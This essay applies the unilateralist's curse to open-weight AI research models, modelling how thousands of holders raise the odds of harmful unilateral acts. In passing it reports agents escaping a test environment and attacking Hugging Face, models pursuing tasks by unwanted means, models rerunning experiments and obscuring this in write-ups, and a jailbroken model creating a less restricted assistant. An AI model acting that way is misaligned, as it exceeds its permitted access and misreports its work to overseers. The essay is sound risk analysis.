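# The unilateralist's curse among thousands of holders of research-capable AI models

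## The unilateralist's curse and open-weight research models

When any one of many well-meaning actors can take a step alone, someone tends to take it more often than is good. This tendency is called the unilateralist's curse. Each actor judges the step separately and with some error, so the outcome depends on whoever overrates the step most. The name comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The journal version is *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The effect matters for AI policy because developers now publish powerful models for anyone to download, and because AI models do a growing share of AI research.

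In one of the paper's cases, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the earth by emitting sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each government decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the global average temperature falls by almost one degree. The nineteen refusals make no difference because refusing does not undo the cooling.

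The *initiative* is the step being considered, here the release of the aerosols. Its *true value* is what it is worth to everyone together, which is negative if it does net harm. An actor's *estimate error* is the difference between its estimate and the true value. If the true value is negative, a government that judges it correctly or underestimates it does nothing, but one that overestimates it far enough acts, and everyone is affected. Each additional actor adds another chance of an overestimate that large. If the initiative is a good one, having many actors does little damage, because a few timid governments hardly matter when any of the others will act.

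Bostrom and colleagues assume that all the actors want the common good and differ only over what would serve it. They also assume no bias towards action, since the actors' errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. The model still produces a surplus of harmful initiatives, so better motives alone would not remove it.

The model assumes that the actors judge independently. If all twenty governments took their figures from the same climate simulation, an error in it would mislead them all, and their twenty opinions would be little more informative than one. The model also assumes that one actor is enough to carry out the initiative. If a cooling scheme needed aircraft from ten nations, the sceptics would have a say in whether it went ahead. Finally, the model assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. This is reasonable for aerosols but much less obviously so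 for AI, where the same experiment might be safe in a well-guarded laboratory and reckless elsewhere.

Real cases are less clear-cut. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's case is harder to judge. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the reaction, realized that this could lead to a bomb, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on one, and his disclosure set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues decline to call his disclosure a mistake, which seems right.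 The curse is a claim about how often groups go wrong over many such decisions, so no single case can establish it.

### The winner's curse

Auction theorists already knew of a closely related effect. Suppose several oil companies bid to drill a stretch of seabed without knowing how much oil is there. Their estimates scatter around the truth, and the company with the highest estimate wins and tends to pay more than the oil is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse as more companies bid, for the same reason that twenty governments with aerosols are more dangerous than two.

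The cases differ in whom the decision is for. A bidder buys for itself and loses its own money if it errs, whereas a unilateralist acts on behalf of everyone, and everyone bears the consequences of an error, including those who judged correctly. Rational bidders protect themselves through bid shading: they ask what the rights are worth *given that* nobody else valued them so highly, and offer less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues apply this idea in one version of their principle of conformity, the proposal that actors in such situations reduce their likelihood of acting alone until the group's bias disappears. A company that bids every year can learn this from its losses, but it is less clear how anyone would learn it from an initiative that happens only once.

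The curse also qualifies a familiar argument for trusting crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns people who are each more often right than wrong and who err independently. As their number grows, their average estimate moves closer to the truth, but their highest estimate moves further above it. So a large group that would decide well by voting can decide badly if its most enthusiastic member decides for it, even though the people and their opinions are the same.

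### Open weights

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude consist mostly of very long lists of numbers, called weights or parameters. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* (November 2026) gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples. A long and expensive training process sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to what a user types.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send it requests. The developer can refuse a request, bar a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source AI in the strict sense, which would also include the training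 data and code. Many developers who describe their models as open publish only the weights. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but this matters little for the curse because they can copy it.

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models, once published, come with "no undo button", because people can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely. The built-in safeguards don't reliably survive either. A user can cheaply remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards this way by accident. Licences offer limited protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

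The curse is worse for steps that people cannot reverse. When they can reverse a step, the harm is wasted effort and perhaps repeated reversals by those who disagree. Releasing open weights is partly irreversible even before any holder acts, because a developer who regrets the release cannot reduce the number of people able to use the model.

### What it means for a model to do AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results and choosing which ideas to try next. Models can contribute to this work to very different degrees, which the usual label, "recursive self-improvement", doesn't distinguish. Ramez Naam points out in *Can AI self-improvement overcome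 diminishing returns?* (October 2026) that people use the term for anything from a productivity gain for human researchers to a runaway ascent to superintelligence.

At the modest degree, AI helps researchers with work that a person plans, delegates in parts and checks. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had achieved this with what it calls an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

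From here on, a *research-capable model* means one that can do most of the work of AI research with little human help. People might still choose the direction and judge the results, but the model would design the experiments, run them and act on the findings. Building a successor without needing a person at any stage is a further step. Anthropic writes of that step that "we are not there yet", and OpenAI says it does not know how to get there safely.

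The unilateralist's curse arises with research-capable models, even before there are successors that build themselves. If a person still supplies the goal, that person's estimate of its value decides whether the work begins. When a model removes the need for a skilled team, an optimistic person has fewer colleagues to persuade.

At the closed labs, AI does more than help researchers but does not yet automate most of their work. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* (September 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development from end to end, under supervision, in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) at the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from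 23% in March. The figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Outside tests show weaker results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two leading closed models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. At comparable training times, the better of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Both models also reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups obscured this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) describes a separate test in which agents had six days to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers.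 The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both attempts. One technique and two papers make a small sample, and newer models have appeared since. Still, both tests, like the labs' own reports, suggest that the models are weak at judging what to pursue and when to give up on it.

### The near-tie

Suppose a few closed labs reach research capability and keep the weights private. Some months later, another developer publishes an open-weight model with roughly the same capability. The *lag* is the time between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. In a *near-tie*, the lag is only a few months, so no developer has a long lead. Once the open-weight model is published, every person or organisation with a copy and the means to run it is a *holder*.

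This is a scenario. As of November 2026, nobody has shown that an open-weight model can automate AI research.

The strongest claim to the contrary comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2026 it presented Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights the following week. In one demonstration, described in The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026), Alibaba gave the model a paper on selecting training data, without any starter code. Over about five days the model reproduced the paper's six main results, tested 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics benchmark. Alibaba later said that the model had completed 33 cycles of improvement over a month of fully automated runs. Philstar's *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026) reported that the model's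 score on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of capability tests, rose from 40 to 45.

All of these figures come from Alibaba. The company credits the higher score to both automated training and post-training techniques, which adjust a model after its main training run, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from automation. Raising an existing model's score is also a narrower task than most AI research. Naam calls Alibaba's claims strong but still sees no clear evidence of self-improvement with that degree of autonomy.

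A less direct test suggests the opposite. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had given 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science to nine models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the models' 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems, and every paper from those three models broke at least one standard of research integrity. Several closed models did no better on integrity. None of the problems were in AI research, and the papers were judged by a model whose verdicts on scientific quality matched those of human scientists only about two thirds of the time.

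There are still reasons to take the near-tie seriously. Özcan and colleagues describe how, in 2025, OpenAI announced a closed model and the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced a comparable open-weight one. New closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic then pulled ahead, but DeepSeek soon came close again with an update. The open-weight developers also want research capability for themselves. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, said in September 2026 that about 60% of the net proceeds from a US$5 billion fundraising round would go towards its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In the same article, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts American companies several months ahead of China.

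Neither point is conclusive. A short lag on general benchmarks need not mean a short lag in research judgment, where even the closed models are weak, and a developer that reaches research capability might decide to keep those weights private. The near-tie is uncertain, but plausible enough to plan for.

Bostrom and colleagues drew most of their graphs for five agents, which is close to the number of leading AI labs. Five labs know who the others are, and their directors can call one another before doing anything drastic. Once the weights are public, people in many countries can also make the same decisions. These people have never heard of each other, and nobody has counted them. What changes when there are thousands of actors instead of five?

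## From five actors to five thousand: what the numbers do

Bostrom and colleagues answer this question with a formula for the simplest case. Suppose N actors are considering an initiative whose true value, V*, is negative. Each actor estimates that value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors in their estimates are independent and follow the same distribution.

If the initiative is worth −1, an actor goes ahead only when its error is greater than 1, because a smaller error still leaves the estimate below zero. In general the error has to exceed −V*, which is a positive number because V* is negative. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single actor then holds back with probability F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody acts, so the probability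 that the initiative happens is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

To put numbers on this, we have to assume how the errors are distributed. Bostrom and colleagues use a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1, and about 95% between −2 and 2. Value is measured in the same unit, so an initiative worth −3 does harm equal to three times the standard deviation of the actors' errors.

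For an initiative worth −1, F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. The probability that at least one actor does so is 29.2% with two actors, 40.4% with three, 49.9% with four and 57.8% with five. The paper rounds up slightly when it describes the probability as "passing 50% for just four agents".

A convenient summary is the *even-odds value*, the true value at which there is a 50% chance that at least one actor acts. A group usually carries out anything better than this and leaves alone anything worse. For five actors it is −1.13.

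### A thousand times as many actors

With 5,000 actors, the even-odds value falls to −3.64. An initiative worth −3, which five actors would carry out 0.7% of the time, now happens 99.9% of the time. Only one actor has to go ahead, and although almost all of them still judge the initiative correctly, on average about seven of the 5,000 overestimate it badly enough to act.

With more actors, the initiatives carried out are therefore more harmful as well as more numerous. The expected loss from an initiative is its harm multiplied by the chance that somebody carries it out. With five actors, this loss peaks at about 0.58, for initiatives worth about −1, while with 5,000 it peaks at about 3.1, for initiatives worth about −3.2.

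The extra actors bring very little benefit to offset the risk they add. Five actors would all wrongly refuse an initiative worth +0.5 only 0.3% of the time, so the other 4,995 would rarely help. This assumes, as the model does, that one actor's success is as good as many and that any of them would do the job equally well.

Still, a thousandfold increase in the number of actors moves the even-odds value by only 2.5 standard deviations. The group's behaviour depends on its highest error, which grows slowly as actors are added. It averages 1.16 standard deviations among five actors and 3.68 among 5,000.

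The reason is that large normal errors are extremely rare. The chance of an error above x shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−x²/2), so N actors will produce very roughly N × e^(−x²/2) errors that large. That number equals one when x is √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. For five and five thousand actors, this formula gives 1.79 and 4.13, which are too high, but it grows at about the right rate. Multiplying N by a thousand adds only 6.9 to ln N, and taking the square root slows the growth further. Another thousandfold increase, to five million actors, would move the even-odds value only to −5.14.

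So it matters little whether open weights end up with 2,000 holders or 20,000, since the even-odds values are −3.39 and −3.98. The difference between five holders and thousands matters much more.

The slow growth also gives some protection against the worst initiatives. The chance that any of 5,000 actors goes ahead with a given initiative worth −5 is 0.14%. But holders of a research-capable model would face many initiatives. If they faced 500 worth −5, with fresh errors in judging each one, the chance that somebody would carry out at least one is 51%.

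### Condorcet's theorem in reverse

The same actors would rarely err if they decided by majority vote. For the initiative worth −1, each of the five actors is wrong 15.9% of the time, but a majority is wrong only 3.1% of the time. If any one of them can act alone, the group errs 57.8% of the time. Increasing the number of actors to 5,000 would almost eliminate errors under majority vote, but would make an error almost certain if each could act alone.

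Condorcet's jury theorem predicts the improvement under voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that very large groups become practically infallible, has also shaped the field. That conclusion is controversial, mostly because it assumes that voters err independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

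Even under the theorem's assumptions, somebody is almost certain to be wrong as a group grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel of independent advisers looks divided. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet at least one adviser is wrong on 88% of questions, and at least two disagree with the rest on about 61%. Somebody taking advice can still follow the majority, but when one actor can carry out an initiative alone, a single dissenter who favours it can go ahead despite the majority.

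### Larger errors and heavier tails

The size of the actors' errors matters more than the number of actors. If the standard deviation of their errors doubles, the even-odds value for 5,000 actors also doubles, from −3.64 to −7.27. Adding actors would have the same effect only if their number rose to about four trillion. Making holders better informed, which shrinks their errors, is therefore a powerful way to reduce the risk.

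A general lean towards caution helps less with a large group. Suppose every actor underestimates initiatives by 1, on top of its random error. For five actors this almost removes the problem, moving the even-odds value from −1.13 to −0.13. For 5,000 it remains at −2.64. The notes to the working paper by Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that pessimism can offset the curse for a while, but if large enough overestimates are possible at all, the probability of action keeps rising with N. (Differences in how much estimated value actors require before they act have a similar effect to differences in bias.)

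The only exceptions are distributions with an upper limit. If errors were spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which also gives a standard deviation of 1, no actor would carry out an initiative worth −2, however many actors there were.

Real errors seem more likely to depart from the bell curve in the opposite direction. A normal distribution describes errors well when they build up from many small independent mistakes. But people also make single large mistakes, such as relying on a buggy simulation or a theory that was wrong from the start, and everything they conclude afterwards is badly off.

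Statisticians often represent such cases with a Student t distribution. With 3 degrees of freedom, it looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, so extreme errors are far more common. For a fair comparison, it is rescaled here to keep the standard deviation at 1. An overestimate of more than 5 then occurs once in about 620 judgments, compared with once in about 3.5 million under the normal distribution.

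Switching to a heavy-tailed error distribution has a much larger effect with 5,000 actors than with five. Most errors in such a distribution are small, so with five actors the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead falls from 57.8% to 37.9%. The chance for one worth −3 rises, but only to 3.4%. With 5,000 actors, the value at which an initiative has even odds of going ahead moves to −11.5, and the chance for one worth −5 rises from 0.14% to near certainty.

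The highest error also grows faster with N when errors are t-distributed. The chance of an error above x falls only in proportion to 1/x³, so the highest error grows with the cube root of N. Another thousandfold increase, to five million actors, multiplies the even-odds value by ten, to about −115.

The reassuring figure of 0.14% is the least reliable number in this section because it depends on a guess about which shape describes holders. A small group provides little evidence about that shape. Five labs could make careful decisions for years without anyone finding out how wrong the most mistaken of 5,000 holders would be.

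### Shared errors

The curse is strongest when actors' errors are independent. Suppose instead that each actor's error has a private part and a part common to everybody, each contributing half the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Any two actors' errors then have a correlation of 0.5, though each actor is as accurate as before. For 5,000 actors, the chance that somebody carries out an initiative worth −3 falls from 99.9% to 29%.

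The chance of action on a given occasion now depends heavily on the common part. It is about 5% if the common part is zero, about 95% if the common part is one standard deviation towards optimism, and 0.04% if it is one standard deviation towards pessimism.

Sharing errors doesn't change how likely any particular actor is to go ahead, so the average number who do is still about seven. It only bunches them together, so that nobody acts on 71% of occasions and an average of about 23 actors do on the other 29%. This reduces the expected damage if one release of aerosols is as bad as 23, but not if each additional release adds as much harm as the first.

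Correlation therefore makes a vote less reliable, because the voters' mistakes no longer cancel out. But it helps when any member can act alone, because the group is less likely to contain an outlier.

### The effective number of actors

Here, the *effective number of actors* is the number of independent, fully equipped actors who would create the same risk of somebody going ahead as the actual group does. It accounts for shared errors and for holders who lack the means to act.

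If 5,000 people hold the weights but only 50 have the means to carry out the initiative, the effective number is 50 and the even-odds value is −2.20. This assumes that having the means is unrelated to how one judges the initiative, which may not be true. Bostrom and colleagues point out, in discussing who should get a vote, that some actors are unable to act only because they earlier judged the initiative a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. In the extreme case, where the 50 who can act are the 50 most optimistic of the 5,000, the even-odds value remains −3.64, just as if all 5,000 could act.

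*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a standard formula for shared errors to measure how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ as k grows. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 5,000 is equivalent to about two independent judges.

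Five thousand such holders are more dangerous than two, since Kohli's formula applies to averages and the curse depends on the highest estimate. For an initiative worth −3, the 29% chance above is the same as for 260 independent actors. For one worth −5, the effective number is about 2,500. To overestimate by that much, an actor usually needs a large private error as well as a common one, and two actors seldom make private errors that large at once. Sharing therefore gives less protection against more harmful initiatives.

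The table collects these results. Errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 unless the row gives something else, and the last column is for an initiative worth −3.

| Case | Even-odds value | Chance of action at −3 | Chance of action at −5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 actors | −1.13 | 0.7% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 5,000 actors | −3.64 | 99.9% | 0.14% | 5,000 |
| 5,000 actors, 50 able to act | −2.20 | 6.5% | 0.001% | 50 |
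| 5,000 actors, correlation 0.2 | −3.28 | 70% | 0.14% | 900 |
| 5,000 actors, correlation 0.5 | −2.60 | 29% | 0.07% | 260 |
| 5,000 actors, correlation 0.77 | −1.76 | 8% | 0.01% | 64 |
| 5,000 actors, errors twice as large | −7.27 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 5 actors, heavy tails | −0.80 | 3.4% | 0.8% | 5 |
| 5,000 actors, heavy tails | −11.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5,000 |

### Would holders make the same mistakes?

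Many holders of open-weight models would run the same model, read the same forums and ask the same few AI systems whether their plans were sensible. If all 5,000 holders accepted the answer, they would make something close to one decision.

AI models share many errors. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the three sets of questions Kohli used.

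Using a different developer's model doesn't make errors much more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between leading closed models and a set of small open-weight ones was only 0.07. The higher figure is probably the better guide to a near-tie, in which the open-weight models would be about as capable as the closed ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

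Holders who start from the same weights also wouldn't get identical answers. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed, and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models but well below 1. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family, many of which differed only in their prompts, compared with 0.34 across families. Holders would also fine-tune their copies, describe their plans in different words and leave out different facts.

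Even when models usually make the same mistakes, one may still differ from the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote (84.3% correct) did worse than the best single model (90.5%). Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong. Dissent corrected an error in those cases, but if most models correctly advised against a harmful initiative, the dissenter would be the one that goes ahead with it.

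These tests all mark answers as right or wrong, but a holder has to estimate how good or bad an uncertain step would be, which is closer to forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three leading models estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

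The 0.77 figure probably overstates how similar the AI models' judgment is. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event produces a similar error in everyone who failed to foresee it, even if they reasoned independently. The human figure comes from other work and may not be comparable. Still, the two numbers are a reasonable range to try in the model, from holders who think for themselves (the human figure) to holders who defer to an AI (0.77).

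Whether people do defer is less clear. Spiro also looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but no more than expected if forecasters were just getting closer to the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled, so this is weak evidence about the public.

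AI help can also make people's mistakes more varied. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which one group worked through fifteen cases with an AI's help and then fifteen without it. On the second fifteen, the group's members shared far fewer errors than people who had never had the help (a score of 18.4 against 31.9), and they had also become more accurate. However, this result comes from people who had stopped using the AI, and holders of a model could keep using it.

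People's errors can be correlated even without AI. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reviews evidence that people who decide separately tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways, and that social influence makes their errors more correlated. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, a piece on the forum LessWrong, imagines a population in which 90% take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. A poll would show a large majority agreeing with the guru, but that majority would reflect only one person's judgment.

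The same goes for a forum whose members all admire the same researcher, but only for those who read it. The most optimistic actor decides the outcome, and that actor is disproportionately likely to be someone who reads something else, distrusts the usual advice or never asked for it. The average correlation across holders can be high even when a few of them share almost nothing with the rest.

If the correlation among holders is between 0.2 and 0.77, the chance that at least one of 5,000 carries out an initiative worth −3 is between 70% (at 0.2) and 8% (at 0.77). Most of that range is far below the 99.9% for independent actors. Even a correlation of 0.77 gives only weak protection against milder harms. At that level, somebody carries out an initiative worth −1 about 80% of the time, compared with 58% for five independent actors and 16% for one.

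## Which acts a single holder can carry out alone

The figures for 5,000 actors assume that every one of them could carry out the initiative alone. That is true of some things a holder might do with a research-capable model and false of others. The model by Bostrom and colleagues applies fully only to an act that meets three conditions:

- One actor can carry it out without anyone else's help or permission.
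- Its effects fall on everyone, including those who decided against it.
- One instance is enough to cause most of the harm.

Cooling the earth with aerosols meets all three conditions, while driving a petrol car meets only the first two. Anyone with a car can drive it and everyone shares the climate, but one more car has hardly any effect on the climate.

The table tests four acts that a holder might consider.

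| Act | Can one holder do it? | Do the effects fall on everyone? | Is one instance enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a model without its safeguards | Yes | Yes, if the model can do serious harm | Yes |
| Running research agents online with little supervision | Yes | Only if a failure spreads | Only if a failure spreads |
| Publishing a research advance or stronger weights | Yes, for anyone who has one | Yes | Yes, if the advance is large |
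| Running a self-improvement loop to a dangerous level | Only with enormous computing power | Yes | Yes |

### Sharing a model without its safeguards

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what holders do with it, and holders can remove the refusals. Peter Garraghan, who founded the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without refusals.

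According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, copies spread quickly, and once someone uploads a modified model, people who couldn't have modified it themselves can download it. The first upload has the same effect no matter how many other holders decline to share such a version.

How much harm removing a model's refusals does depends on what the model knows. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen, removing its refusals doesn't teach it. A developer can leave out texts about pathogens and still have a useful product, but filtering works poorly for AI research because the ability to do research is the main reason anyone would want a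 research-capable model.

A holder's decision makes no difference if the developer has already made it. Many companies that publish open models include few significant safeguards, as *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out. The decision also makes no difference if somebody else has already uploaded a modified version. So the curse operates only once for any particular model, probably soon after release. Thousands of modified models are already online.

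Sharing such a model isn't always a mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. A holder could reasonably conclude that defenders need unrestricted models, but a holder who shares one for that reason makes the decision for everyone, even if the conclusion is wrong.

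### Running agents with little supervision

A single holder can set agents to work on a research problem, give them internet access and leave them running overnight. Whether this matters to anyone else depends on what goes wrong. If the agents delete the holder's own files or run up a large bill, other people have little reason to care.

The break-in at Hugging Face was worse, because OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked an uninvolved company. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #178*, writes that OpenAI wants to present this largely as a problem of infrastructure and safeguards. He thinks the underlying problem is that the models try to complete their tasks even by means they know the user doesn't want. Neither explanation is reassuring about other holders, since most will have weaker containment than OpenAI and, if the models were at fault, better containment would not fix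 the underlying problem.

Still, the harm fell mainly on one company. If a hundred holders each caused a similar incident, the total damage would be roughly a hundred times as large, which is serious but isn't what the curse describes. One failure would be enough only if it spread, for example if the agents copied themselves from machine to machine or damaged software that most of the world relies on.

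Some evidence suggests that models would contribute to a failure. Researchers at Mindgard got Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to drop its safeguards, and the model then set up a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. Jim Nightingale, one of the researchers, told CBS News that a jailbroken agent could in theory create a swarm of self-improving agents. However, the second assistant existed only within a test, which falls far short of a program spreading across the internet.

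Size also makes spreading difficult, because the largest open-weight models need so much hardware that few of the computers an agent might break into could run a copy. An agent could get around this by spreading a small malicious program instead, or by controlling other machines remotely. The unilateralist's curse would therefore apply much more closely to unsupervised agents if they were better at hacking or if models were smaller.

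### One-shot and cumulative harm

A harm is *one-shot* if a single instance causes nearly all of it, and *cumulative* if each instance adds its own share. Having more actors increases both kinds of harm, but in different ways.

Let p be the probability that any one holder goes ahead, and suppose that N holders decide independently. If a single instance causes the full harm H, the expected harm is

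H × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

If each instance separately causes a smaller harm h, the expected harm is

h × N × p

For an initiative worth −3 in the earlier model, each holder's chance of acting, p, is 0.135%. With 5,000 holders, a one-shot harm is already almost certain, so adding another 5,000 barely raises the risk. If the harm is cumulative, every 5,000 holders add about seven instances.

The most optimistic holder decides whether a one-shot harm happens. A cumulative harm depends on the total effort of all holders, so the average holder matters more than the most extreme one. If 5,000 equally equipped holders are contributing to a cumulative harm, one more adds only 0.02% to the total, and persuading 90% of them to stop would remove 90% of it. The same campaign against a one-shot harm would cut the expected number of holders who would act from about seven to about 0.7, which still leaves roughly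 a 50% chance that somebody acts.

Fraud, spam and most ordinary hacking are cumulative. They may turn out to be the largest harms that open-weight models do, but they call for the remedies that societies use for pollution or crime, and the unilateralist's curse adds little to our understanding of them. (These categories can overlap, since a long series of small hacks might eventually include one that brings down a power grid.)

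### Publishing an advance or stronger weights

A holder who discovers a better way to train models can post it online in an afternoon. Anyone can then use it, and no one can undo the disclosure. Joseph Rotblat understood this when he kept quiet about the neutrons released in fission.

Developers already treat this kind of disclosure as dangerous. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, access to confidential data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help competitors move faster.

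Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's decision not to disclose exactly what drives the speedup. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that doing so "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also acknowledged that the information is commercially sensitive, which gave Anthropic a second reason to keep it private. But if he is right about the risk, any holder who made the same discoveries could help others go faster by publishing them.

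Few people now have discoveries like that to disclose, but research-capable models could change this. If thousands of holders ask the same model to work on the same well-known problems, many of them may get similar results, and each will then have to decide whether to publish. Holders who share a model also make more of the same mistakes, which reduces the number of independent judgments.

Most advances are small, and publishing another minor improvement to training adds only a little to the many already made. Even a large discovery is often one that somebody else would have made before long, so disclosing it gives others the discovery sooner but doesn't change the outcome. If competitors are nearly tied, though, a few months could be most of the lead.

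A holder must make stronger weights before publishing them, which can be expensive. Others can then copy the published weights without repeating that expense. One well-equipped holder could therefore give thousands of others a model that none of them could have built.

### Running a self-improvement loop

Running a self-improvement loop is the act that people fear most and the hardest for a single holder to carry out. In such a loop, a model does the research needed to build a better model, which then does the next round of research. If a single loop reached a dangerous level, everyone would face the consequences, regardless of how many other loops there were.

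Just running a large model takes powerful hardware. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a common compressed format, each parameter takes up half a byte, so the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes, or 44 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 18 of them, with very little memory left for the text the model is processing. A more precise format that uses one byte per parameter would require 35.

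Krikorian (2026) points out in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that Hugging Face hosts two million open models and that many run on a laptop. But the models that run on a laptop are much smaller than K3.

A holder can run a model without owning the hardware. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to its customers, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. People who use a model this way depend on the host, which may be able to monitor them or cut them off much as a closed lab could. A holder who rents bare servers and loads their own copy is more independent but pays more.

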